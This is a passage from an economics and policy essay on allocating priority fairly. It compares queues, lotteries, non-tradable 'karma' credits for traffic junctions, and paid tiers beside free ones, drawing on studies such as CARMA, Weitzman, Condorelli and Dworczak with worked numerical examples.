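In *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, Hersch and Rowe recommend lotteries for *scarcity*, when some people will never get the good, and queues for *bottlenecks*, when everyone will get it but not at once. The National Park Service, for example, allows 503 non-commercial rafting trips a year through the Grand Canyon, and in 2015 it received more than 20,000 applications. A queue would leave most applicants waiting forever, so Hersch and Rowe recommend sharing out the chance of a trip by lottery. At Yosemite, visitors with a reservation all get into the park that day, though they may wait an hour or more at the entrance. Equalizing their chances of entry would be pointless because they are all certain to get in, but the park can share the waiting fairly, and a queue is the best way to do that.

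A junction is a bottleneck by this test, since every car gets across. But a driver with a job interview at nine o'clock faces scarcity, because perhaps only one of the four cars can cross in time. Hersch and Rowe recognize that a case can look different to the person who wants the good and the person who distributes it, and they mostly take the distributor's side. A traffic controller that does the same will share out minutes fairly but ignore deadlines. To take deadlines into account, it would have to ask drivers about their needs, as medical staff do in triage, or charge a price.

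### Unequal amounts of time

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski deny that queues are equal. In the Bleeding Heart Libertarians post *Sandel on Queuing*, Brennan argues for both of them that a queue merely requires people to give up time instead of money. Although everyone has 24 hours in a day, spending an hour in line is much easier for a retired or unemployed person than for someone with a demanding job. Brennan himself had plenty of time to line up for free Shakespeare tickets at 20, but not at 33.

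This is a good objection to queues in which people get ahead by giving up more time than others, as they do outside the Supreme Court. Software can avoid this by recording when each request arrives and letting people do something else until their turn. Drivers at a red light are stuck in their cars, but they don't get ahead of others by sitting there. The remaining objection is that the same delay is worse for some drivers than for others, which supporters of paid priority already argue.

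Brennan also argues that markets help poor people in the long run by making goods cheaper. He says people who bought a Mercedes S-Class in 1980 helped pay for features that were standard in a cheap Nissan by 2013. That argument applies only to goods that producers can make more of, such as computers or toll lanes, so it doesn't apply to first place at a junction.

### Equal shares for equal claims

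Equal treatment also has a mathematical form. Tokarski (2024), in *Equitable screening*, studies a government that hands out a good, such as vaccines or affordable housing, and wants the public to see the result as fair. Each person has a level of merit, which measures how strong a claim to the good society thinks that person has. Merit rises with how much a person values the good and with how poor the person is. The constraint is

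if merit(A) = merit(B), then amount(A) = amount(B)

The government can't observe wealth or need directly. It can only make people pay or wait, and see who still wants the good. Paying is harder for poor people, and Tokarski assumes that waiting is harder for rich people, whose time is worth more.

Suppose Ana is poor and Ben is rich. The table lists need, the burden of paying a dollar, and the burden of waiting a minute in the same units. Merit is need plus the burden of paying a dollar.

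| | Need | Burden of $1 | Burden of one minute | Merit | Most they would pay | Longest they would wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | $2 | 4 minutes |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $5 | 2.5 minutes |

Ana and Ben have equal merit, but a price of $4 gives the good only to Ben. Both would get it at a price below $2, but then only one person in some other pair with equal merit would get it. Tokarski proved that if the government uses payment alone, it can satisfy the constraint only by giving everyone the same amount.

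Waiting alone does not solve the problem. A three-minute wait gives the good to Ana and not to Ben. Waiting favors the poor, as the constraint requires, but only an unlikely coincidence would make it favor them by exactly the right amount.

Letting people choose between paying and waiting works much better. If people can either pay $4 or wait three minutes, Ben pays, Ana waits, and both get the good. A person as poor as Ana takes the offer only if her need is above 3, and a person as rich as Ben only if his need is above 4. In both cases, people accept if their merit is above 5 and decline if it is below. Tokarski proved that a government that can use both payments and waiting can carry out any rule under which equal merit brings equal amounts and higher merit never brings less. It can do the same with only one of them if it knows how wealthy each person is.

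The constraint therefore rules out charging everyone the same price, as most paid tiers do. It permits prices that depend on income, and it permits combining payment with another burden that is lighter for the poor, such as waiting. A government can easily make people wait for a vaccine or an apartment, but at a junction the good is itself a shorter wait, so people could earn it only by waiting on some other occasion.

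Tokarski also asks which tool does less damage when a government uses only one and the public tolerates some unfairness. Waiting is likely to do less damage where people object strongly to giving benefits to the wealthy, or where they differ more in wealth than in need, but this is not true in every case.

### What people judge fair

Public opinion affects which systems a city can keep running, though it can't settle what is fair. *Deciding who gets what, fairly* (Shaddy and Shah, 2018) reports six studies in which people judged ways of allocating scarce goods. In one, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Fairness in the Allocation of Scarce Goods and Services*, participants rated six schemes for renting popular US Forest Service cabins. The schemes included giving the cabins to those who reserved first, to the highest bidders, or to people willing to pull weeds or enter data.

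Across the studies, people rated schemes based on time as the fairest. Schemes based on physical or mental effort also did fairly well, and extra charges did worse. Participants favored the schemes they thought best showed who wanted or needed the good most, and they suspected that a high bidder might just be rich.

Participants thought allocating by time was less fair when people had unequal amounts of it. In one scenario, applicants could get food benefits only by visiting an office. Fairness ratings fell when participants learned that some applicants worked during office hours, which supports Brennan's complaint about queues.

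These answers fit poorly with strict equal treatment. People seem to like queues partly because they think queues identify the keenest customers, as economists say prices do. In *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services*, Shaddy and Shah (2021) later found that both markets and lines seem more appropriate to people when some want a good much more than others do. When everyone wants it about equally, neither can identify who wants it most, and support for both drops.

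The wording of an offer also affects how fair people think it is. *No time to buy* (Trupia and Shaddy, 2024) reports six preregistered studies with 3,631 participants. In one, 390 online workers read about a ride service with a normal fare of $50 and a normal wait of 20 minutes. On average, they rated the policy's fairness at 4.17 out of 7 when told that customers could pay $5 more to wait five minutes less, and at 5.69 when told that customers could wait five minutes more to pay $5 less.

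In another study, 976 people judged offers from a shoe company, a restaurant or a hair salon. Waiting to save money scored 5.51, better than the 4.11 for paying to save time. When the business listed a fast, expensive option beside a slow, cheap one without describing either as a surcharge or a discount, the score was 4.18, about as low as for paying to save time. Trupia and Shaddy attribute the difference between paying and waiting to suspicion of profit-seeking, and it shrank when the seller was a nonprofit. A city that returned its revenue might therefore meet less hostility than a ski resort does, especially if it described the ordinary tier as a discount. But because people's judgments changed this much with the description, they are weak evidence that either arrangement is unjust.

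Participants in all of these studies rated descriptions of policies. *A Market for Time* (Oberholzer-Gee, 2006) tested what people do in real lines. Oberholzer-Gee told Freakonomics Radio that ten researchers approached hundreds of people at a university cafeteria, a train station, a food court and a motor vehicle office in Philadelphia. Each researcher asked someone near the front to let them cut in, offering between nothing and $10. If asked why, the researcher said only that he or she wanted to pay faster.

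About 45% of people let the researcher go ahead of them when offered no money, and about 75% did when offered $5 or $10. Yet few took the cash, apparently because they thought the stranger was in a real hurry and felt they should not profit from it. As supporters of paid priority expect, the offer conveyed urgency and made people more willing to yield, whereas the childcare fines had made parents less considerate. But the result also supports the other side, because people were willing to do a favor and mostly unwilling to sell their places. Those farther back also had to wait longer and had no say.

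Oberholzer-Gee returned the next day and asked the same people again, offering the same money. This time they were much less friendly, and some told him not to think he could come every day. Their second response is the better guide to how people would react to a paid tier, because paying customers come back every day.

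## The case for priority credits that money cannot buy

Karma credits are meant to turn favors like those in Oberholzer-Gee's experiment into a lasting arrangement by letting drivers who yield earn priority for later. Since money cannot buy the credits, supporters expect bids to reflect the urgency of a trip rather than the driver's wealth.

### How credits circulate

Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, set out rules for users who repeatedly meet in pairs, such as two cars at a junction:

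1. Every user starts with the same balance.
2. At each encounter, both users submit a sealed bid, from zero up to their whole balance.
3. The higher bidder goes first, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The higher bidder pays the bid, either to the user who yielded or into a pot that the system shares among everyone.

After each encounter,

new balance = old balance − credits paid + credits received

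Every credit a user spends goes to another user or back into the common pot, so the total number of credits never changes. If the pot is shared equally, each user, including the winner, receives the total credits spent divided by the number of users.

Suppose three drivers, Alma, Bo and Cy, reach the same junction together every morning. Each starts with 9 credits. The highest bidder goes first, and all three drivers receive an equal share of the credits that bidder spends.

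| Day | In a hurry | Bids (Alma, Bo, Cy) | Goes first | Balances afterward (Alma, Bo, Cy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alma | 6, 2, 1 | Alma | 5, 11, 11 |
| 2 | Bo | 1, 6, 2 | Bo | 7, 7, 13 |
| 3 | Cy | 1, 2, 6 | Cy | 9, 9, 9 |
| 4 | Alma and Cy | 6, 1, 9 | Cy | 12, 12, 3 |
| 5 | Alma and Cy | 6, 1, 3 | Alma | 8, 14, 5 |

After three days, each driver has gone first once, on the day it mattered to them, and all are back to 9 credits. On the fourth day, Cy bids all 9 credits to beat Alma. He is late again on the fifth day, but he has only 3 credits left, so Alma goes first. The balances add up to 27 throughout.

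### Why people save their credits

If drivers compete for priority only once, they have no reason to be honest about their urgency, because a credit is worthless afterward. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* gives a simple example of how a second day changes this. A priority lane has room for half the drivers each day. Each driver has one token to use on either of two days, and a 50% chance of being in a hurry on each day.

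Suppose using the lane is worth 1 on a calm day and 10 on a hurried one. A driver who is calm on the first day has the most reason to use her token if nobody else does, since she is then sure to get in, but she gains only 1. If she waits, everyone will use their tokens on the second day, so she has a 50% chance of getting in. That trip will be worth 5.5 on average, so the saved token is worth 2.75. Saving it is better whenever a hurried trip is worth more than three times a calm one.

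Karma credits have no final day. In the model that Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues use, a user chooses the bid that minimizes

urgency × chance of losing + α × expected future losses

where urgency is the harm from yielding this time, and future losses depend on the balance that the bid leaves. The number α, between 0 and 1, is how much the next encounter counts compared with this one. With α at 0.98, avoiding a loss of 10 ten encounters from now is worth about 8.2 today, so a user would not give it up to avoid a loss of 1. With α at 0.7, it is worth less than 0.3, and the user would spend the credits now.

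When everyone reasons this way, the outcome is hard to predict, because a user's chance of losing depends on what others bid, which depends on their balances, which depend on everyone's earlier bids. The researchers therefore treat the users as a population so large that no individual can affect it. They look for a bidding rule that is each user's best choice given the distribution of balances, and a distribution that stays the same when everyone follows the rule. They prove that at least one such equilibrium exists, but leave open whether there is only one and whether people would learn to reach it.

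Elokda and colleagues then simulated 200 users with 1,000 encounters each. The harm to a user from yielding was usually 1 but occasionally 10, and users often had some warning of an urgent day. Users who were short of credits bid nothing when they expected an urgent day to come. With patient users, both payment rules came close to the result of an all-knowing allocator that always served the more urgent user, and they shared access much more evenly than it did.

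Credit systems work badly when users are impatient, particularly if winners pay the other user directly. Users who care only about the present bid all their credits, and eventually one user holds all the credits at any given time. A coin toss then decides nearly every encounter that doesn't involve that user. Sharing the payments among all users works better because it gives credits to those who have run out, but someone has to manage the shared pool.

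Too much patience is also a problem. Users who value the future exactly as much as the present hoard credits, bidding one when their need is urgent and none otherwise. Many users then have no credits when they need one. One remedy is to tax balances and redistribute the proceeds. The researchers tested a tax of 0.005 × balance², which takes half a credit from a user who holds 10 and 2 credits from one who holds 20.

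### A fast lane that takes only credits

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a morning commute. In its model, 9,000 drivers pass through a bottleneck that can handle 60 cars a minute. A fast lane with a fifth of the capacity stays free of congestion, while queues form in a slow lane with the rest. Each driver chooses when to leave and how many credits to bid. The highest bidders in each 15-minute period get the fast lane, up to its capacity, and all drivers share the credits spent at the end of the day.

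The researchers first gave all drivers the same pattern of urgency, with delay six times as costly on one day in five as on the others. Karma cut the average time in the queue by about 20% and the average cost of travel by about 30%, compared with leaving the road alone. The best possible toll on the fast lane produced almost exactly the same reductions.

The toll and karma had different effects when the researchers varied income. They gave 20% of drivers a delay cost that was always six times that of the other 80%. With the toll, the richer drivers filled the fast lane and never queued. The poorer drivers queued for about 37 minutes on average, as they would have with no toll. With karma, both groups used the fast lane in proportion to their numbers, and each queued for about 30 minutes on average.

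This result is less favorable to karma when measured in dollars. Suppose a minute costs a poorer driver 10 cents and a richer one 60 cents. Counting only time in the queue, 100 drivers lose about $750 with no policy, $600 with karma and $300 with the toll. But if richer drivers' losses are given a welfare weight of one-sixth to cancel the difference in income, total losses are the same under karma and the toll, and karma spreads them more evenly. Karma's advantage therefore depends on assuming that the sixfold gap reflects wealth rather than need.

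The researchers also proved that karma leaves every type of driver better off on average than no policy, even when their patterns of urgency differ. The proof assumes that all drivers want to arrive at the same time, but the result also held in simulations with two desired arrival times. The proof compares karma only with an unmanaged road, so it does not show that everyone would prefer karma to a toll with a rebate.

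A scheme could also let people sell their credits for money. Drivers who yield would then get cash, and the government would not collect any. Elokda and colleagues did not simulate this, but they argue that richer people would buy more credits and so get more of the road. Giving low-income drivers toll credits also softens a money price, but richer drivers can still outspend them.

A variant called CARMA+ gives up to four times as many credits to people who travel at the edges of the rush hour. In the simulation, it cut average queuing by a further 36% compared with the toll. The comparison is uneven because the toll affected only the fast lane, while CARMA+ also rewarded drivers in the slow lane for avoiding the peak. An operator could pay a similar reward out of toll money.

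The researchers admit that karma bidding is harder to implement than other policies and less intuitive for commuters, and that CARMA+ makes this worse. Their simulated drivers solve a difficult planning problem every morning without error.

### What happened when people played

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people could manage bidding with priority credits. They recruited 400 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them into groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, a computer paired participants at random and gave them ten seconds to bid. Everyone started with 9 credits and could hold at most 18. The winner of each pair scored points equal to his or her urgency in that round, and higher scores earned more money.

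Half the participants had an urgency of 1 or 5 with equal probability. The other half had an urgency of 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Within each half, some could bid any amount up to their balance, while others could bid only half their balance or nothing.

Nineteen of the 20 groups scored higher than the expected score from coin tosses. The median group gain was modest, at about 5% when urgency was frequent and moderate and 9% when it was rare and severe. A coin toss earns each pair an average of 3 points a round in both versions. An allocator with full information about urgency would earn 4 points in the frequent-urgency version, since at least one of the two has an urgency of 5 three-quarters of the time, and 4.5 in the rare-urgency version. The possible gains were therefore 33% and 50%, and the typical group achieved less than a fifth of them.

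The most common mistake was to bid too much when little was at stake. The worst-scoring tenth of participants bid about the same whether or not they were in a hurry. But people whose bids were, on average, within about one credit of the best strategy gained nearly as much as the theory predicts, and most who were three credits off still gained something. A simple choice between bidding half and bidding nothing worked about as well as free bidding.

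Practice or training may help a lot. When the researchers ran one version with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, the median student gained 37%, compared with 13% for the median online participant. Commuters would probably resemble the online participants more than the students at first, but they would have years to learn.

To judge fairness, the researchers ranked participants by how much they gained and compared each tenth with the same tenth under coin tosses. Every tenth did better with karma except the bottom one, which had a median loss of 52%, compared with an average loss of 34% under coin tosses. Most people in the bottom tenth had stopped responding, and the computer bid zero for them. Without these dropouts, the bottom tenth did about as well as under coin tosses.

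Only 23 of the 400 people dropped out, but a city could not set such people aside so easily. On a real road, those who do not bid might be people who lack a phone, find the system confusing or have no time for it. They would keep collecting credits but lose priority to those who bid.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and some failed, including one that karma would come within 10% of the best possible result. They also replaced their planned measure of fairness, the spread of final scores, because by that measure a scheme in which everyone did equally badly would look fairer than one in which everyone did better by different amounts. The reason is good, but they chose the comparison by tenths after registering the study.

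### People who are always in a hurry

Karma lets people move priority from their calm days to their urgent ones. It offers little to someone without calm days, such as a home-care nurse who drives from one patient to the next. In the simulations of paired encounters, most users were urgent 10% of the time. When Elokda and colleagues made a tenth of the population urgent half the time, those users won only 44% of their encounters, while the others won 51%. An all-knowing allocator would have let the more urgent group win 68%.

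The researchers regard this as a strength because it stops people from gaining by always claiming to be in a hurry. It also follows from the standard of fairness that *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* adopts. This standard, called Nash welfare, multiplies people's gains instead of adding them.

Suppose two drivers share ten trips in a fast lane, each worth $6 to one driver and $1 to the other. The sum of their gains is greatest if the first driver gets all ten trips. If the first driver gets x trips, the product is

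6x × (10 − x)

which is greatest when x is 5. It would still be greatest at 5 if the 6 were a 60. The paper proves that karma can produce the allocation with the highest product under certain conditions, for example when the resource is so scarce that people get it only at their most urgent moments.

Karma credits remove the influence of wealth by ignoring all lasting differences between people, including differences in need. They give no extra priority to someone with a high salary or to someone with a disability that makes every minute in the car painful.

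The 2025 paper proposes giving some people, such as emergency caregivers, greater access rights. A person with twice the usual weight would get twice the usual share of the credits the system hands back. If everyone competes for a single resource, that person would also get it twice as often in the long run. This could solve the nurse's problem, but officials would have to decide who qualifies, and people would again have a reason to exaggerate. Karma would then account only for how each person's needs change from day to day.

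### Illicit sales, visitors and newcomers

An operator that forbids the sale of credits still has to enforce the rule. If the winner's credits go directly to the other user, two drivers who meet at a junction can arrange a sale. The seller bids 10 credits and the buyer bids nothing, so the buyer receives the 10 credits and pays the seller in cash later. Dividing the winner's credits among all users prevents this, because on a road with 9,000 users the buyer would receive only about a thousandth of a credit.

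But sharing does not stop people from renting out their accounts. The operator could tie each account to a car, but rich households can buy more cars. Elokda and colleagues say this happened when Chinese cities rationed driving by license plate. Tying accounts to people would be safer, though the operator would have to check who is driving. If illicit sales became common, karma would turn into a system of tradable credits, in which richer drivers get more priority and poorer ones get some cash.

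Visitors are harder to include. A tourist who starts with no credits can't outbid anyone, but one who gets a starting balance has no reason to save it. Suppose the 9,000 commuters hold 90,000 credits, and the road gives 10 credits to each of 100 new visitors a day. If the visitors spend everything, the commuters will hold twice as many credits after 90 days. Bids will rise to match, and credits saved for an urgent day will buy about half as much priority as before. The operator could prevent this by taxing balances and canceling the credits it collects, or by leaving visitors in the slow lane, as the CARMA model does with people who do not take part.

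People who plan to leave soon face a milder version of the problem. In the simulations of paired encounters, users who gave little weight to the future got somewhat less access than patient ones. The tax on balances removed most of this gap.

A credit system can also work badly when some regular users never need to spend their credits. In one CARMA simulation, 2% of drivers wanted to arrive before the rush began. They could do so by bidding zero, so they received credits every day, spent none and tended to end up with all the credits in the system. The researchers fixed this by giving no more credits to any driver who had reached a cap of 30.

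### Wider use and missing revenue

The closest thing to karma in regular use is the system that Feeding America, a network of American food banks, uses to distribute donated food. Members bid for the food with "shares", and the shares that winning bidders spend are returned each day to all members in proportion to the number of people they serve. According to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, the system made donations move more freely and won participants' trust. Food banks save shares for times when other donations are scarce, as the theory predicts. But the bidders are organizations whose staff know what they need, the number of people they serve is a ready measure of need, and they are bidding for food rather than for a few seconds at a green light.

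The 2025 paper describes direct bidding as unreasonable for ordinary citizens and proposes that software bid for them. A driver might only have to tell the software whether they are in a hurry that day. This would avoid many of the errors in the experiment, but drivers would have to trust the software to decide how much future priority to give up.

The paper also considers a single account for many city services. Someone who charges an electric car at night could use the credits for a priority lane in the morning, and someone who rarely drives could spend them on other services. In theory, joining two services makes nobody worse off on average, because each person could keep the same share of both and will trade only if it helps. This assumes that people judge their own interests well. The paper warns that some poor households might damage their health by accepting colder homes in exchange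 for faster commutes, which is a reason to keep heating and transport separate.

Karma raises no money. Its supporters see political value in this, since drivers cannot suspect the city of charging them to fill its budget. New York's congestion charge faced decades of resistance and began in January 2025 at $9 instead of the $15 first proposed. But a city that chooses karma over tolls has to find the money for new lanes and buses elsewhere. Credits also compensate people poorly if they are seldom in a hurry. Karma gives a driver who always goes last only the right to go first, while an auction with a rebate gives her cash that she can spend on rent.

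## The case for a paid tier beside a free one

A toll lane beside a free one raises money, which karma credits do not, and still leaves a usable road for people who can't pay. Supporters of this arrangement reject both charging everyone and banning payment. The economic case for it starts from the problem that a high offer may come from someone with a great need or from someone with a lot of money.

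### Sorting by need and sorting by income

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared two ways to divide a fixed supply. One sells it at the price that balances supply and demand, and the other gives everyone the same ration. Suppose a city has enough time on a shared computer for 10 hours per resident. In Weitzman's model, each resident would buy

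hours = A − B × λ × price + need

where A and B are constants, need is how far the person's wants lie above or below the average, and λ is the value of an extra dollar to that person, with the average set at 1. Poor people have a high λ, so a price deters them more. The ideal is to give each person 10 hours plus or minus their need, which is what they would buy if everyone had the same income.

Equal rations miss this ideal because they don't vary with need, and a price misses it because income also affects what people buy. Weitzman measured each error by its average squared size. If need moves a typical resident's purchase up or down by 3 hours and income moves it by 2, rationing has an error of 9 and the price an error of 4, so the price is better. If income moves purchases by 5 hours instead, the price has an error of 25 and rationing is better. Rationing also compares better when the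 market price is higher, because income then has more effect on what people buy.

Weitzman left out what happens to the money collected, and warned that this might be the most important consideration. He added in a footnote that the best two-tiered scheme would work better than either a single price or a single ration, but that such schemes are hard to set up. That difficulty matters less now that software can run two tiers as easily as one.

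Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, allowed the designer to choose any scheme. The designer wants to give identical items to people with a certain trait, such as urgency, but can learn only what they would pay. Anyone who would pay more must get at least as good a chance of an item, because otherwise people would pretend to want it less. The best scheme then depends on how average urgency changes as willingness to pay rises:

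- If urgency rises throughout, the designer should sell to the highest bidders.
- If it falls throughout, the designer would like to serve the lowest bidders first, but then everyone would bid low. The best remaining choice is to ignore bids and use a lottery or a ranking by visible traits.
- If it rises and then falls, the designer should cap the bids and hold a lottery among people who bid the maximum.
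- If it falls and then rises, the designer should sell to people who meet a minimum bid and give away whatever is left by lottery.

The last scheme, a paid tier beside a free one, would suit a service for which many of the lowest bidders are poor people in a hurry, the middle bidders are financially comfortable people who can wait, and the highest bidders are all urgent cases. Condorelli compares it to theaters in London and New York that sell expensive tickets early and leftover seats cheaply at the last minute. The operator has to ban resale, or high bidders will buy the free places from the people who won them.

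Condorelli also concludes that a price can't be ruled out just because a service is meant to meet need rather than make money, which is a common objection to selling it. If people in greater need tend to offer more, selling the service gets it to them.

### A model with unequal welfare weights

A city that pays rebates cares about revenue, unlike Condorelli's designer. *Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) counts the value of both the service and the money. It finds that holding prices down and rationing can be better than charging the ordinary market price when people's behavior in the market reveals large inequalities.

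*Inequality and Market Design* (Dworczak, 2024) sets out a simpler version. Each person has a willingness to pay, r, and a welfare weight, λ. The designer knows how these are distributed in the population but cannot see either for any individual. Someone who gets the service with probability x and pays t gains rx − t, which adds λ(rx − t) to total welfare.

The designer can learn r, the amount a person would pay, from that person's choices. Asking about λ, the person's welfare weight, is useless because everyone would claim to be the kind of person who gets the best terms. The designer therefore has to rely on λ(r), the average welfare weight of people who would pay r. If half the people who would pay $2 have a weight of 3 and the other half have a weight of 1, then λ(2) is 2. If poor people have higher weights and tend to pay less, λ(r) falls as r rises.

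Suppose willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the operator returns all revenue equally. The value to society of serving someone with willingness to pay r is then

V(r) = W(r) + r − (1 − r)

where W(r) adds up the welfare weights of everyone who would pay more than r. To serve people at r, the operator has to lower the price to r, and everyone who would pay more benefits too. W(r) is the value of that benefit, r is what the newly served person pays, and 1 − r is the revenue lost on the others. If every weight is 1, V(r) is simply r, so the operator should serve whoever would pay the most.

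As r rises, V(r) changes at the rate 2 − λ(r). If λ(r) never exceeds 2, V(r) never falls, and a single price is best. Where λ(r) exceeds 2, the designer would rather serve people who offer less, but cannot put them ahead of people who offer more. The designer can at most give everyone in some range the same chance. Dworczak shows that the best design never needs more than two tiers, one that guarantees service at a price and one that offers a chance of service for less or for free. Whether it needs the second tier depends on capacity.

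The number 2 comes from the waste in a lottery. Suppose the most that each of 200 people would pay for a service is spread evenly between 10 and 30 cents, and the price is 20 cents. The 100 who value the service most buy it. They pay $20 in total and gain an average of 5 cents each, or $5 in total. If the operator instead offers all 200 a half chance of buying at 10 cents, it still serves 100 people but collects only $10. The 200 people gain an average of 5 cents each, or $10 in total.

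The operator has given up $10 of revenue to provide $5 of extra benefit, because the lottery serves some people who value the service less. That is worthwhile only if a dollar to these 200 people counts more than twice as much as a dollar to the average person. Anyone who would pay more than 30 cents still prefers guaranteed service at 20 cents. The *Supplement to "Redistribution Through Markets"* (Dworczak and colleagues, 2021) gives the same explanation for a market's sellers and shows that the factor of 2 does not depend on an even spread.

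### A ferry with a paid and a free line

Suppose a city ferry's first sailing has room for 90 of every 100 waiting cars and must fill every space. The other 10 take the next boat. The amounts drivers would pay to be on the first sailing are spread evenly between nothing and $1. Drivers who would pay less than 25 cents have an average welfare weight of 3 and the rest have an average of 1/3, so the average for all drivers is (0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 1/3) = 1.

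Since 3 is more than 2, a single price may not be best. V(r) is −r below 25 cents and (5r − 2)/3 above, so it falls from 0 to −0.25 and then rises to 1. The operator should give the same chance to everyone whose r is between zero and √0.1, or about 32 cents, the point where V(r) equals its average over that range.

About 68 of the 100 drivers would pay more than 32 cents to sail, and they get guaranteed spaces. The other 32 enter a free lottery for the remaining 22 spaces, so each has about a 68% chance. A guarantee therefore raises a driver's chance of sailing by 32 percentage points. For a driver who values sailing at 32 cents, that increase is worth 0.32 × 32 cents, or about 10 cents, so the operator charges 10 cents for a guarantee.

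A single price that fills the ferry would also be 10 cents, since 90 of the 100 drivers would pay it. The table compares these designs with a free lottery for everyone, in weighted dollars per driver. Rounding affects some totals.

| | Single price of 10 cents | 10 cents, or a free 68% chance | Free 90% chance for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebates | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Gains from sailing, drivers below 25 cents | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.084 |
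| Gains from sailing, drivers above 25 cents | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| Welfare index | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.225 |
| Index if the revenue is lost | 0.165 | 0.196 | 0.225 |
| Index if every weight is really 1 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.450 |

The two tiers beat the single price by only about 3.5%, even though the weights differ ninefold. Drivers who would pay between about 3 and 25 cents gain. Everyone else loses up to 2.2 cents because the rebate shrinks. This includes the drivers who would pay the least, because they value a larger rebate more than a free chance at a space they hardly want.

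The operator also has to return the revenue. If it wastes the money, the free lottery is the best of the three designs. In this example, two tiers beat the free lottery only if the operator returns at least 43% of the revenue, and a single price beats it only if the operator returns at least two-thirds.

The designer must also be right about how willingness to pay relates to need. If low offers come from people who don't mind waiting, rather than from poor people, every group has a weight of about 1 and the free tier only wastes spaces. This can happen even in a very unequal city, because λ(r) depends on who makes each offer, not just on how many people are poor.

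The rule that the ferry must sail full is just as important. If the operator could leave spaces empty, it could charge 40 cents, carry 60 cars and raise the index to 0.300. Most of this would come from collecting 24 cents per driver from people with low weights and sharing it equally among everyone. The model therefore supports a free tier on this ferry only if the city has another reason to fill the boat, such as a legal duty to carry as many people as possible.

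The case is stronger for a service that everyone values. If every driver were willing to pay 14 cents more, so that offers ran from 14 cents to $1.14, the best design would have two tiers and fill the ferry even without a rule that it must sail full. The case also depends on capacity, because with room for fewer than 68 of every 100 cars, a single price would be best even if the ferry had to sail full.

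### What the operator can observe

An operator often knows more about people than how much they would pay. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) adds labels the operator can check, such as an income bracket, and lets services differ in quality. A slow service can count as a low-quality one, so its results also apply to waiting times.

They give the example of two people who offer $500,000 and $50,000 for the same house. The one who offers less is probably poorer. But if tax records show that both have the same income, the gap more likely reflects different tastes, though one of them may still have a hidden problem such as poor health. The more an operator can check directly, the less it needs a lottery to find people in need.

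If the operator can identify a needy group, it could simply serve the whole group free. Akbarpour and colleagues show that this is never the best policy if the operator can send the group cash instead. If it can't, and everyone in the group has the same welfare weight, free service for all requires at least that

group's weight × average willingness to pay ≥ value of a dollar of revenue × highest willingness to pay

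The left side is the benefit from giving one place to a random member of the group, and the right side is the benefit from selling it to the member who would pay the most. If the amounts members would pay are spread evenly between $0 and $1, their weight must be at least twice the value of a dollar of revenue. If the amounts are spread evenly between $1 and $2, the weight need only be a third higher than that value. Free service for a whole group therefore works best when its members value the service about equally. Akbarpour and colleagues think this may be true of food stamps but is less likely for public housing, where as many as a third of households qualify in some countries. For housing, they suggest a low-priced lottery for the most basic homes and rising prices for better ones.

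When one group gets service free and another buys it at market prices, the best plan often gives the free group the middle qualities and sells the highest and lowest to the buyers. People in the free group can't pay more for better service, so only the average quality they receive matters. A wide range of quality is useful among buyers because it gives those who value quality most a reason to pay more.

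Greater concern for the poorest does not always justify a larger free tier. In one set of examples where revenue goes back to the group, the best share to hand out by lottery peaks at about 20%, then shrinks toward zero as the designer's concern narrows to the people who would pay least. The designer then gives little weight to nearly everyone else and mainly wants to raise money from them.

When the users are companies, a plain market is usually the better choice in the model, because a dollar in the public budget probably does more good than a dollar given to a firm bidding for radio spectrum. By the same reasoning, a city could charge delivery companies for priority while keeping a free tier for residents.

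An income tax might still do the redistribution better. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* examines what a government should do when an income tax alone isn't the best policy. In one case, low earners have to keep some money for basic needs, so those with a strong need for a particular good can't buy enough of it. The best policy there combines the income tax with a subsidy on small purchases of the good and a tax on large ones. The government can do this by giving everyone a basic amount and taxing any extra they buy, which is much like a free tier with a paid one above it.

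People may also be able to buy the service elsewhere. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) studies programs whose users always have access to a competitive private market, which limits the terms a government can impose. A city that charged too much for priority on its own computers would lose its richer users to commercial providers, along with the revenue meant to support the free tier. It would not have this problem with priority at a junction, because drivers can't buy a green light from anyone else.

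### Credits and discounts for low-income drivers

A road agency can help poorer drivers use the paid lane instead of relying on a free lane alone. Two programs in the San Francisco Bay Area do this. One, on US-101 in San Mateo County, gives low-income drivers a choice between credits for express lane tolls and credits for public transit fares. The other, elsewhere in the area, gives toll discounts to people with incomes below twice the federal poverty level, and larger discounts if they carpool.

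Chiu, Jalota and Pavone (2026), in *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing*, compared the two methods. In their model, each stretch of highway has an express lane with a toll and a free lane beside it. A driver's cost for using the express lane is

minutes × value of a minute + toll × (1 − discount)

Drivers with credits pay no cash, but their total tolls over several days cannot exceed their budget. The researchers assume that these drivers never add their own money.

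Suppose the toll is $4 and the express lane saves ten minutes. One low-income driver values a minute at 20 cents and another at 5 cents, so the time saved is worth $2 to the first and 50 cents to the second. Neither would pay the full toll. With a 75% discount, the lane costs $1, and only the first driver will use it. If each driver instead gets $8 in credits a week, both can use the lane twice a week.

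Discounts therefore favor the low-income drivers who would pay most to save time, while credits give access to everyone who receives them. Discounts also bring in money, because the people who use them still pay part of the toll. Whether that is good depends on how much the agency values revenue compared with low-income drivers' costs. Chiu and colleagues measured the total cost to society as

a × low-income drivers' costs + b × other drivers' costs − c × toll revenue

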